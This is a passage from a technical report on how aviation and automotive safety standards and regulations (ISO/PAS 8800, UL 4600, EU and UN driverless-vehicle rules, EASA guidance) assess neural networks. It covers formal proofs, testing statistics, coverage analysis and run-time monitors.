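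- The signs are ones found on British roads.
- Each labelled box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it.
- Every type of sign has the same number of samples.
- The samples represent every viable combination of the listed conditions.

These are requirements on the data, so there is no property of the network to prove. An ordinary program can check the last two completely, because the dataset is finite. Whether the images are "sufficiently representative" is still a matter of judgement. In the example, the images were taken in Germany with a different camera. The engineers remove signs that aren't used in Britain and argue that the cameras are comparable.

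The last requirement is the most demanding. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign, there are 74,304 cases, but the dataset has only about 52,000 images. The engineers merge some rare types of sign, and some combinations may not be viable. They also create synthetic images where real ones are scarce, especially for heavy rain. Even so, many cases can have only a few examples, so the data provide little evidence of how reliable the network is in each of them.

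### Verifying the trained model

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 defines verification as confirming, through objective evidence, that specified requirements have been met. A formal proof would fit this definition. Besides evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements, ISO/PAS 8800 requires "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality".

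The more specific requirements concern tests. Developers must test every component that can run on its own, and then the integrated AI system. Each component test needs pass/fail criteria, and together the tests must adequately verify the requirements within the specified input space. As developers assemble the components, they must verify that the result matches its design and still meets the requirements. Finally, they must confirm that the AI system meets its assigned safety requirements inside the larger vehicle system.

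Hawkins lists four methods, taken from ISO 26262, for deriving the component tests. Developers must use an appropriate combination of them:

- analysing the requirements
- dividing the inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the component should treat alike
- testing boundary values
- guessing likely errors from knowledge or experience

Formal methods are not among them. The second method, which uses one test to represent a group of inputs, is weaker for a network than for ordinary code. In a program, the same few lines of code may handle every input in a group, so one test can represent them all. But a network may give different answers to two similar foggy images. A successful test on one is therefore limited evidence about the other, though a local proof could help.

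Hawkins doesn't cover every requirement or reproduce the specification's accompanying guidance, which may include formal methods as an option. The specification's section on methods for AI components is titled "Methods for testing the AI component". In the introduction, ISO refers readers to the first part of a separate series on the robustness of neural networks, but not to the second, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), which is about formal methods. The references are only examples, so the omission is weak evidence that ISO doesn't require proof. But Hawkins lists the verification requirements in detail, and would probably have included proof if ISO required it.

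In the stop-sign example, people who did not develop the model assemble a separate verification dataset. It includes extra images at the extremes of the listed conditions and of difficult combinations, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light. The engineers have to show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. A verifier could not prove this from the network alone, because it is a comparison with human performance.

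They use the DeepCert method, which Hawkins says provides both "test and formal verification evidence". The selected model keeps the required score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins doesn't say which part of this result, if any, is a proof. The score is an average over images, so a formal proof would have to cover a narrower claim.

One such property concerns a single image under every amount of haze up to a limit. A simple model of haze blends each pixel of the original image x₀ with a fog colour c:

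x(h) = (1 − h) · x₀ + h · c, for every h from 0 to 0.5

This set of images is much more relevant to fog than small independent changes to each pixel. It is also easier to analyse in one respect, because only the number h varies. The small network used earlier can show how a proof would work:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

With two pixels as inputs, f measures the contrast between them. Suppose the component reports the edge of a sign when f is at least 0.3. In the clear image, the pixels are 0.9 and 0.1, and the fog colour is 0.8 for both. Blending adds the same amount of fog to each pixel, so the fog colour cancels out of the difference:

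x₁ − x₂ = (1 − h) · (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.8 · (1 − h)

The first ReLU therefore outputs 0.8 · (1 − h) and the second outputs zero. The contrast falls steadily from 0.8 in clear air to 0.4 at h = 0.5, so the component reports the edge at every haze level in the range. It would first fail just above h = 0.625.

A developer could combine such proofs with statistics. If a verifier proved for 9,300 of 10,000 verification images that the network finds the sign at every haze level up to 0.5, the detection rate across all 10,000 would be at least 93% throughout that range. This would support MLR2 but would not establish the required average precision, which also depends on false detections and box placement.

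The guarantee would cover only those 10,000 images and this model of haze. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but the model applies haze uniformly across the image. DeepCert was also developed for image classifiers, which only assign a label. The sign detector also has to place a box, and a proof about the label would not verify the box's position.

If the network can't meet the requirement in thick fog, the developers can add training data, change the design or negotiate a narrower requirement. Hawkins gives the example of a system that only has to work up to a certain level of fog. A proof could then cover exactly the permitted haze levels for each image, but the vehicle would also need a reliable way to tell when the fog was too thick.

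### Early use by the industry

In mid-2026, companies were still working out how to apply ISO/PAS 8800. For *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) conducted twelve interviews with industry professionals and researchers, and six more to evaluate their recommendations. Some people knew the specification, but formal company-wide procedures for following it were "largely absent". This small sample suggests that individual engineers took up the specification before their employers did.

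UL Solutions, a safety company, offers training and consulting to help organisations comply. The topics include assurance arguments, data, safety analysis, and the verification and validation of AI systems. An assessor checking a company against the requirements that Hawkins lists would look for test results and a justified argument. The company could receive a favourable assessment without anyone having proved a property of the network.

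## What do UL 4600 and vehicle-approval rules ask for?

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves each project to argue that its AI component is safe. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision, takes the same approach for the whole vehicle. It lists topics the safety argument must cover but mostly leaves the choice of evidence to the developer, so a formal proof is generally optional. The European Union's binding approval rules for driverless vehicles require audits, documents, tests and reports on vehicles in use. They have no requirements specific to neural networks, although some of their wording covers more situations than anyone could test. Similar United Nations rules were still not in force in December 2026, and the US federal government has no equivalent.

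### How UL 4600 works

A developer using UL 4600 has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument divides one broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, said the company's top-level claim was that its vehicles are "sufficiently safe to be on public roads". He added that nobody could pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it.

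UL chose this approach because of machine learning. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, UL said that the usual prescriptive approach to product safety is not practical for autonomous products.

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by a list of "prompt elements", which are points for the developer to consider. Each prompt is labelled mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and the label determines how freely a developer may leave it out. UL 4600 mainly prescribes topics rather than grading methods as ISO 26262 does, so even a strongly worded prompt may leave the method open.

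According to UL, the standard also sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass/fail criteria for safety. The developer has to choose and defend the limits, including any that a verifier will check.

An independent assessor then examines the safety case. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor need not come from outside the company and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team do the substantive technical assessment. If a safety case included a formal proof, those experts would therefore judge whether the verifier was sound and its assumptions reasonable.

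The current edition of UL 4600 appears to be the third. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced it in March 2023. The new edition mainly added self-driving trucks. Safe Autonomy had expected a new version every year or two, but in June 2026 the online store of ANSI, the American standards institute, still listed UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) as the most recent.

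### Machine learning in UL 4600

UL 4600 covers the validation of any machine-learning function in a life-critical application. According to the published scope of the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), it does not mandate specific methods for most of the work products developers must supply. A general requirement to prove properties of neural networks would contradict that design. Individual prompts in the standard could still suggest formal analysis, and developers can use it without any prompt.

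The scope text for UL 4600 on GlobalSpec includes the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including training data for machine learning. If a developer collected few images of people in wheelchairs, the safety case has to address the consequences. A proof about the finished network can't fill that gap, because it applies only to the images an engineer chooses.

**Performance.** The standard sets no pass mark, so the developer decides how often the network must detect a pedestrian and explains why that rate is enough. Test results are the natural evidence that the network achieves it.

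A developer could use tests on noisy images, local proofs or both to support a robustness claim, such as the claim that sensor noise doesn't make the system miss a pedestrian. UL 4600 is technology-neutral and permits any of these, provided the developer justifies the choice in the argument.

**Changes after deployment.** Developers have to maintain the safety case throughout the product's life. After retraining, they would have to repeat any proof. This might take only minutes for a small network, but if the verifier runs out of time on the new version, the developer loses evidence that the safety case relied on.

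### A proof inside a safety case

Consider the claim "within its operational design domain (ODD), the vehicle detects pedestrians in time to avoid hitting them". How early is "in time"? The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, provides a formula. The vehicle must avoid a collision with a pedestrian who may start to cross if the time to collision is greater than

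v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the vehicle's maximum deceleration, ρ is the delay before it starts to brake, and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For most vehicles, the regulation assumes 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. Multiplying the time by the speed gives the distance the vehicle needs:

D(v) = v²/12 + 0.25v

At 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, this is 27.3 metres.

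Suppose a small network decides when to brake. It receives the speed and the distance to the pedestrian, and it brakes as soon as the distance falls to

g(v) = 1.1v + 1.65 · ReLU(v − 10)

The developer wants to show that g(v) is at least D(v) at every speed from 0 to 20 m/s (72 km/h). The graph of g consists of two straight lines that meet at 10 m/s, while the graph of D curves upward. A straight line that is on or above such a curve at both ends of an interval stays on or above it in between. It is therefore enough to check three speeds:

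| Speed | Distance needed, D | Distance at which the network brakes, g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 0 m |
| 10 m/s | 10.83 m | 11 m |
| 20 m/s | 38.33 m | 38.5 m |

The network passes at all three, so it brakes early enough at every speed in the range. This is an exhaustive proof of a global property, and a developer could enter it in the safety case as evidence for the claim "the vehicle brakes early enough once it knows where the pedestrian is". Several neighbouring claims would still need other evidence:

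| Neighbouring claim | Why the proof doesn't support it | Evidence that could |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes achieve 6 m/s² | The proof assumes it. At 5 m/s², on a wet road for example, the car would need 31.9 metres at 60 km/h, but the network brakes at 29.3 | Brake tests |
| The measured distance is correct | If the camera overestimates it by 10%, braking starts at 26.7 metres and the car hits the pedestrian at about 10 km/h | Comparison with measured distances |
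| The camera network finds the pedestrian | The braking network never receives a distance for a pedestrian whom the camera network misses | Tests on images and on the road |
| The test images represent the pedestrians in the ODD | This is a claim about data | Analysis of the data set |
| The vehicle recognises when it has left its ODD | The proof covers speeds and distances, not fog or snow | Tests at the limits of the ODD |

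The original claim was about detection, which the braking proof doesn't address. A verifier could add a local proof for each test image in which the camera network finds a pedestrian. These proofs would support the narrower claim that slight noise doesn't make the network miss pedestrians it has already found, but not the claim that it finds someone carrying a large umbrella if no test image shows such a person.

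A well-built safety case makes this kind of gap easier to notice. If a developer used the local proofs as direct support for the claim "pedestrians are detected within the ODD", an assessor checking for completeness should ask what evidence covers pedestrians who look different from those in the images.

Outsiders may never be able to find out whether a safety case includes a formal proof, because UL 4600 does not oblige developers to publish their safety cases. Safe Autonomy notes that an assessment report states how far the developer conforms to the standard, not what the case contains. A top-level claim like Uber's shows what a company intends to demonstrate, but not whether the supporting evidence includes a proof or how good that evidence is.

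### What the law demands

The EU and UN rules demand much the same kinds of evidence, while US federal rules demand far less:

| | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Draft UN Regulation No. 185 | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety management audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety argument | Yes, called a "safety concept" | Yes, a safety case | No |
| Track and road tests | Yes | Yes | None for the driving system as a whole |
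| Reports from service | Yes | Yes | Crash reports |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, for certain uses | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Mostly proposals to adapt equipment standards |

### The European Union

Regulation 2022/1426 applies to fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and to automated valet parking. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle does not increase the overall risk compared with a human-driven vehicle in similar service. The European Commission suggests an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), but manufacturers may justify another measure. A verifier couldn't derive such a rate from a network alone, because the rate also depends on how often dangerous situations occur. Road tests before launch would be far too short to measure it.

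Approval therefore combines several kinds of evidence, including an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, the company's processes for managing safety from design to decommissioning. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, carries out the audit. The auditors must be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, the first published version of ISO 21448. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority must withdraw it if it finds major failings that the company doesn't address at once.

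The manufacturer also submits its safety concept, which explains how the design keeps risk acceptable both when something fails and when everything works as intended. The manufacturer must support this concept with a hazard analysis and validation results. The authority makes spot checks to establish that the argument is "understandable and logical" and that the manufacturer has put it into practice. The manufacturer can keep the detailed analysis confidential and on its own premises, where inspectors can examine it.

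The authority must then conduct or witness at least a minimum set of tests on a track and on the road, leaving out scenarios outside the vehicle's ODD. In one test, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h. The rule behind this test requires a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h or less to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the vehicle must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. Manufacturers may also use simulations if they show that the results are credible, but simulations can't replace the physical tests.

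After approval, the manufacturer must report critical events, such as collisions that injure someone, without delay. It has a month to report other serious problems that it needs to remedy, and it must report each year on how the system has performed.

The regulation never mentions neural networks or formal proof. A few provisions nevertheless bear on what a network does:

- The manufacturer has to list every input variable, with its working range and its effect on the vehicle's behaviour. For the braking network, this list would give a verifier the range of speeds and distances to cover. For a camera it is much less useful, since the full range of every pixel includes every possible image, most of them meaningless.
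- If the system uses "continuous learning algorithms", which EASA does not currently accept in aviation, the manufacturer must document how they process data.
- The manufacturer must demonstrate "adequate robustness" of the perception systems against faulty sensor data and adverse weather. This provision appears among the rules for varying test parameters, which suggests that the Commission expects tests.
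- The pass/fail criteria have to apply to "all safety-relevant combinations of parameters" that may occur in the approved conditions. For conditions that nobody has tested, the manufacturer must still demonstrate that the vehicle is safely controlled.

The last of these comes closest to requiring proof. Read literally, it applies to every combination of speed, curve, light and traffic in the ODD, and no set of tests could show that it is met in all of them. But the manufacturer has to demonstrate this "to the satisfaction of" the authority, as part of the assessment of its safety concept. That assessment relies on hazard analysis, validation results and reasonable coverage of scenarios. A manufacturer could use the braking proof to support part of its argument, but an authority can also accept a reasoned case based on tests.

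The newest part of the rules has the same gap between wording and evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for automated valet parking in March 2026. Until then, a small-series scheme limited manufacturers to registering 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year in the EU. The Commission is lifting this limit for valet parking first. A vehicle using automated valet parking may travel at up to 30 km/h and must avoid "all collisions" with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path.

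The amendment prescribes test scenarios, whereas a formal property would typically cover all cases. In one scenario, testers place the smallest road user that the manufacturer says the system can detect at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The vehicle must stop each time and continue once the path is clear. The authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can order additional scenarios. Because eight locations are a small sample of a car park, compliance also depends on the manufacturer's safety concept and the audit.

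### The United Nations rules

A UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case, a safety management system, credible testing and continuous monitoring in service. The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) also reports the adoption. The rules consist of two parallel texts, a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and a Global Technical Regulation that countries put into effect through national rules.

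In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to draft Regulation No. 185. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of them object. This treaty procedure takes longer than Connected Automated Driving expected when it said the rules would enter into force within about a month.

The new rules centre on the safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft Global Technical Regulation, describes this as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities would judge whether the test environments and simulations are suitable, and could require demonstrations, audits or more tests. A UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs indicates that the drafts rely more on safety management, the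 safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with fixed pass marks.

This gives manufacturers more opportunity to use formal proof than a fixed list of tests would, because they can support a claim with any relevant evidence. It also makes a requirement for proof unlikely. The summary of the Global Technical Regulation, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), lists virtual, track and real-world testing as the means of validation and does not mention formal verification.

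Guidance on what counts as evidence may matter more to manufacturers than the rules themselves. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) aims to help manufacturers, authorities and inspectors apply the requirements consistently. It was still a draft in mid-2026, with a revised version due in September. The UN group could recognise formal proof as one form of evidence in the guidance without reopening the regulations.

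### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority examines a safety case before a driverless car goes on sale. The federal safety standards that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is revising mostly concern equipment, and they assume a human driver. Three proposed NHTSA rule changes would adapt the standards for gear selection, windscreen clearing and lights to vehicles without manual controls. Another would do the same for brakes, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), since such vehicles generally have no brake pedal. These changes would make a driverless car easier to certify, but they don't address whether its networks recognise a pedestrian.

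NHTSA's proposed *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* would have given the agency more access to the evidence. It set out a voluntary national framework for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles. Crowell reports that NHTSA has withdrawn the proposal.

The main remaining federal requirement to report information applies after a crash. AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework* reports that NHTSA is keeping its standing order on crash reporting, which covers automated driving systems and certain driver-assistance systems. A crash report can reveal that a network missed a pedestrian, but the order doesn't require anyone to show beforehand that the network won't miss one.

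The federal position could change. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes many bills in Congress that could create a federal framework for automated vehicles. NHTSA has also asked for public comments on the UN's draft (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). In October, NHTSA (2026) sent the UN working group an outline with possible chapters on safety cases, safety management, and verification and validation with "advanced testing methodologies". None of the chapter titles mentions formal methods.

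## What evidence is accepted in place of proof, and how far does it reach?

In both aviation and road transport, applicants rely mostly on tests as evidence for a learned component. They can add an analysis of how well the tests cover the operational design domain (ODD), a monitor that switches the component off, a pilot or driver who can overrule it, and records of its performance in service. Each of these rests on assumptions that a proof would not need. For tests, simple arithmetic shows how much they can establish.

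### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a component fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in operation. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, that chance is just under 5%. A developer who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001. In general, after n tests without a failure,

p < 3/n, with 95% confidence

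One failure raises the number of tests needed for the same claim from 3,000 to about 4,700, and a second raises it to about 6,300.

The same rule works for hours of operation. Applied to the probability limits for aircraft systems, it gives these figures:

| Failure condition (assurance level) | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit | Time on 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
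| Minor (D) | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| Major (C) | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| Hazardous (B) | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic (A) | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

EASA and the joint SAE–EUROCAE committee go no higher than level C for now. That limit is roughly where testing alone stops being practical, though neither body gives this arithmetic as its reason.

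The problem long predates machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. On average, engineers would have to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see one failure. Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten the testing enough. When Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

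Engineers can sometimes shorten testing by running it faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program with one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, could reach the target in 1.3 years. A flight-control program takes about ten inputs a second, so it gains nothing at that testing speed. Computers have since become much faster, and a network can process stored images in bulk. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that greater speed makes far longer simulated tests feasible, but it is then uncertain whether the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are correct can be trusted. For a camera network, the uncertainty is whether the simulated images look like real ones and whether their labels are right.

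The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent, that they represent real operation, and that the network does not change afterwards. Video frames from one landing are not independent, so 3,000 of them are much closer to one test than to 3,000.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result with a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. To give even odds on a billion failure-free hours, the observer must either watch the program run without failure for a billion hours or start with a strong belief in it. They also show that the target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at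 least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

### Giving a network a failure rate

Makers of ordinary avionics software don't have to run such tests, because DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that this omission is deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini criticized the same approach in the standard's predecessor, DO-178B. By their account, the industry demanded a very low failure probability, found that no one could demonstrate it, and accepted weaker evidence instead. Other engineers have used the same arithmetic to defend the standard, arguing that it is pointless to require a failure rate nobody can demonstrate.

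This position is harder to hold for a trained network, because its developers have measured how often it makes errors. A frozen network is a fixed function, but the images it receives arrive more or less at random, so it has an error rate in operation. Engineers can include that rate in the system's safety assessment alongside hardware failure rates. Under EASA's guidance, test-set performance already goes into that assessment. Pai expects regulators to make system-level targets mandatory, but finds that current guidance doesn't explain how to derive a model's requirements from them.

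In Pai's example, a camera and a neural network look for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the crew. The failure condition is classed as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which traces how component failures combine into a system failure, limits the learned component to 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation.

The network looks at 12 successive images of a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore misses a sign only if the network fails on seven or more of the 12. If the network misses each image with probability 0.1, independently of the others, then

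P(at least 7 misses in 12) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

This is well within the budget. The highest miss rate that meets it is about 0.124. By this calculation, a network that misses one image in ten can be part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the network misses each frame independently. Successive frames show the same sign in the same light, so a network that misses one is more likely to miss the next. If one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network misses it in every frame, and the network misses slightly under 10% of the images of other signs, the average miss rate per image is still 10%. But the system misses at least one sign in 1,000, which is five times the allowed rate.

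Pai recognises that the frames aren't independent and uses the calculation only to set requirements. Developers have to verify those requirements by testing with realistic sequences. By the 3/n rule, 15,000 separate approaches to signs with no misses would directly support the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but that is a large test campaign for a system whose failure counts as minor.

Pai also estimates how many images developers need to measure the miss rate itself, using Hoeffding's inequality. This result limits how far an average over a random sample is likely to stray from the true average, whatever the underlying distribution:

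n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerated difference and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 26,393 independent images, and halving ε would quadruple that number.

The requirements cover only missed signs, and Pai leaves false alarms to later work. Pai also assumes that the camera works and that nothing else in view resembles a "No Entry" sign.

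### Covering the operating domain

EASA wants evidence that the test data cover the operational design domain (ODD), but it leaves open how to show that the coverage is complete enough. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues propose a method in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026) and try it on VerticalCAS, an experimental collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend.

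Each input is divided into bins, for example 100 for the difference in altitude and 60 for the seconds until the aircraft are closest. Five inputs give 55,296,000 combinations. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice cuts this to 192,000. Physical limits rule out many more. For example, with five seconds left and a closing speed of at most 3,200 feet a minute, two aircraft more than about 370 feet apart vertically can't come within 100 feet of each other. Such exclusions leave 76,416 combinations to test.

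Stefani and colleagues then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations and found that they covered 2,001 of the combinations, or 2.6%. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, so the low figure is little evidence about the system, but it does show that a large data set can miss most combinations. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

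Stefani and colleagues exclude encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, on the grounds that these are not dangerous. This exclusion is questionable because a faulty network could tell a descending pilot to climb back towards the other aircraft, and the tests would not reveal it.

A combination also counts as covered once one data point falls into it. Stefani and colleagues stress that this shows only that someone tested the combination, not that the network behaves correctly there. For a network with so few inputs, a verifier could take each bin as its region X and try to prove a property for every input inside it. A successful proof would be much stronger evidence than coverage.

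Full coverage doesn't make the data representative either, and the 3/n rule needs representative data. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the data for each input with the distribution expected in operation. The altitude data filled about 90% of the bins, but most values lay within 500 feet of zero, while the expected distribution spread out to 2,800 feet. The data clearly failed on one measure of the mismatch but were rated "good" on another. EASA sets no threshold for either measure, and the expected distribution was an expert's assumption. An applicant would have to agree the measure, the threshold and the expected distribution with the regulator before a test result could support a failure rate.

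### Statistical certificates

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a two-stage process for turning sampling into a formal certificate. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must tolerate. The developer or an independent body then estimates the failure probability with the existing tools RoMA and gRoMA, and the system passes if the upper limit of the estimate is low enough. Separating the stages is useful because it forces someone accountable to state publicly how much risk is acceptable.

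RoMA tests one input at a time. It runs the network on many slightly disturbed copies of the input and records the highest score the network gives any wrong answer on each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category, such as images of pedestrians, averages the results, and calculates the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality.

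Neither tool needs access to the network's weights, and both can handle networks far too large for a verifier. On small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, where an exact count is possible, Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of the true value in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

That accuracy is good enough to distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 10%. Levy and Perl, however, illustrate their scheme with an emergency braking system for cars and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and there it runs into trouble:

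- On a bell curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the average. A few thousand samples rarely include anything beyond four. The estimate would depend on the shape of the curve in a region where there are no data, and a test for normality mainly checks the middle.
- To get a margin of 10⁻⁹ from Hoeffding's inequality with 99% confidence, gRoMA would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a billion images a second, that would take 73 years.
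- gRoMA samples only images that the network already classifies correctly. Like a set of local proofs, the certificate would leave out every pedestrian whom the network misses in the undisturbed image.

The braking example is an outline without measured results, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that industry has not adopted the tools. They also report that the bell-curve assumption sometimes fails, for example when they add typing errors to a language model's input. The formal guarantee then no longer holds, even though the estimates were still accurate. The approach looks much more plausible for modest targets, such as one failure in 1,000.

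### Combining proofs with tests

A partial proof can reduce the number of tests needed to bound a network's failure probability. Suppose a verifier has shown that a network answers correctly throughout a region that contains 90% of the inputs it will receive. Failures can then come only from the other 10%. If developers run 3,000 tests on inputs drawn from that remainder and see no failure, the failure probability there is below 10⁻³, and the overall probability is below 10⁻⁴. Without the proof, they would have needed 30,000 tests to establish the same overall bound.

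*Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (Walker and Lomuscio, 2024) develops this idea for test sets that contain errors. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for bounds that hold with a stated probability. In the paper's example, a network gets 5 of 100 test inputs wrong. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 12.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is below 17.2% with 95% confidence.

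If a verifier has covered regions that hold 21% of the expected inputs, the chance that this bound is wrong falls by half, from 5% to 2.5%. The margin shrinks much less, from 12.2 to 11.1 points under Walker and Lomuscio's formula, and running about 21 more tests would shrink it by the same amount. They list 21% coverage as enough to halve the bound itself, but this appears to be a mistake because it contradicts their formula.

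The benefit holds only if the test inputs are independent of one another and of the choice of verified regions, and the network is correct, not merely consistent, throughout those regions. Developers also have to know how much of real operation the regions contain, which they can estimate by collecting fresh data and counting how many points fall inside.

For a camera network, the count would almost certainly be zero, because no new photograph will be close enough to an old one to fall inside the region of a local proof. Thousands of such proofs could therefore leave the statistical bound unchanged. A network with a few physical inputs is a better candidate, since a verifier may be able to cover a large part of its operating range. Walker and Lomuscio present only theory and leave its practical use to future work.

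### Monitors and fallbacks

Engineers can design a system to handle a learned component's misbehaviour instead of showing that the component never misbehaves. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes an architecture for this, called run-time assurance, as an alternative to assurance at design time. A safety monitor checks the complex function (here, the learned component), its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the function is not working correctly or is driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function.

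The monitor can be as simple as the line of code that discards detections of impossibly tall pedestrians. It can enforce a limit for every input without any analysis of the model's weights, and it keeps working after retraining.

Like a verifier, a monitor needs a precise definition of what is unsafe, and it also needs a way to measure it. Speed, height and distance from a centreline are easy to check if the aircraft has another sensor for them. No simple monitor can tell that a camera-based neural network has overlooked a pedestrian, because the monitor would have to find the pedestrian itself. The system also needs a safe alternative if the monitor detects a problem, and enough time to carry it out.

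This architecture lets a component with modest evidence serve an important function. ASTM requires the parts of the run-time assurance system to meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment. The monitor and the recovery function can meet the high level because they are conventional software, as Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues. The learned component may still behave unexpectedly, so engineers would ideally use formal methods to verify that the architecture keeps the system's behaviour safe. A European applicant would have to settle with EASA whether the split justifies a lower level for the learned part, since Issue 02 of the concept paper allows no reduction for items inside that part.

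If the learned function does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and the system's limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the monitor and fallback can fail in at most one of every 10,000 dangerous cases. A run of 30,000 tests without a failure could show that they meet this limit. But the tests must consist of situations in which the learned function goes wrong, and these may be difficult for the monitor too. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs written by separate teams. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Engineers therefore can't multiply the two failure rates to find how often both will fail.

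There is a way around this if the backup is simple enough to be free of faults altogether. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how such an architecture leads to a formula that any engineer can calculate. In its basic form, it is

P(system fails when needed) ≤ P(main channel fails) × P(backup contains any fault)

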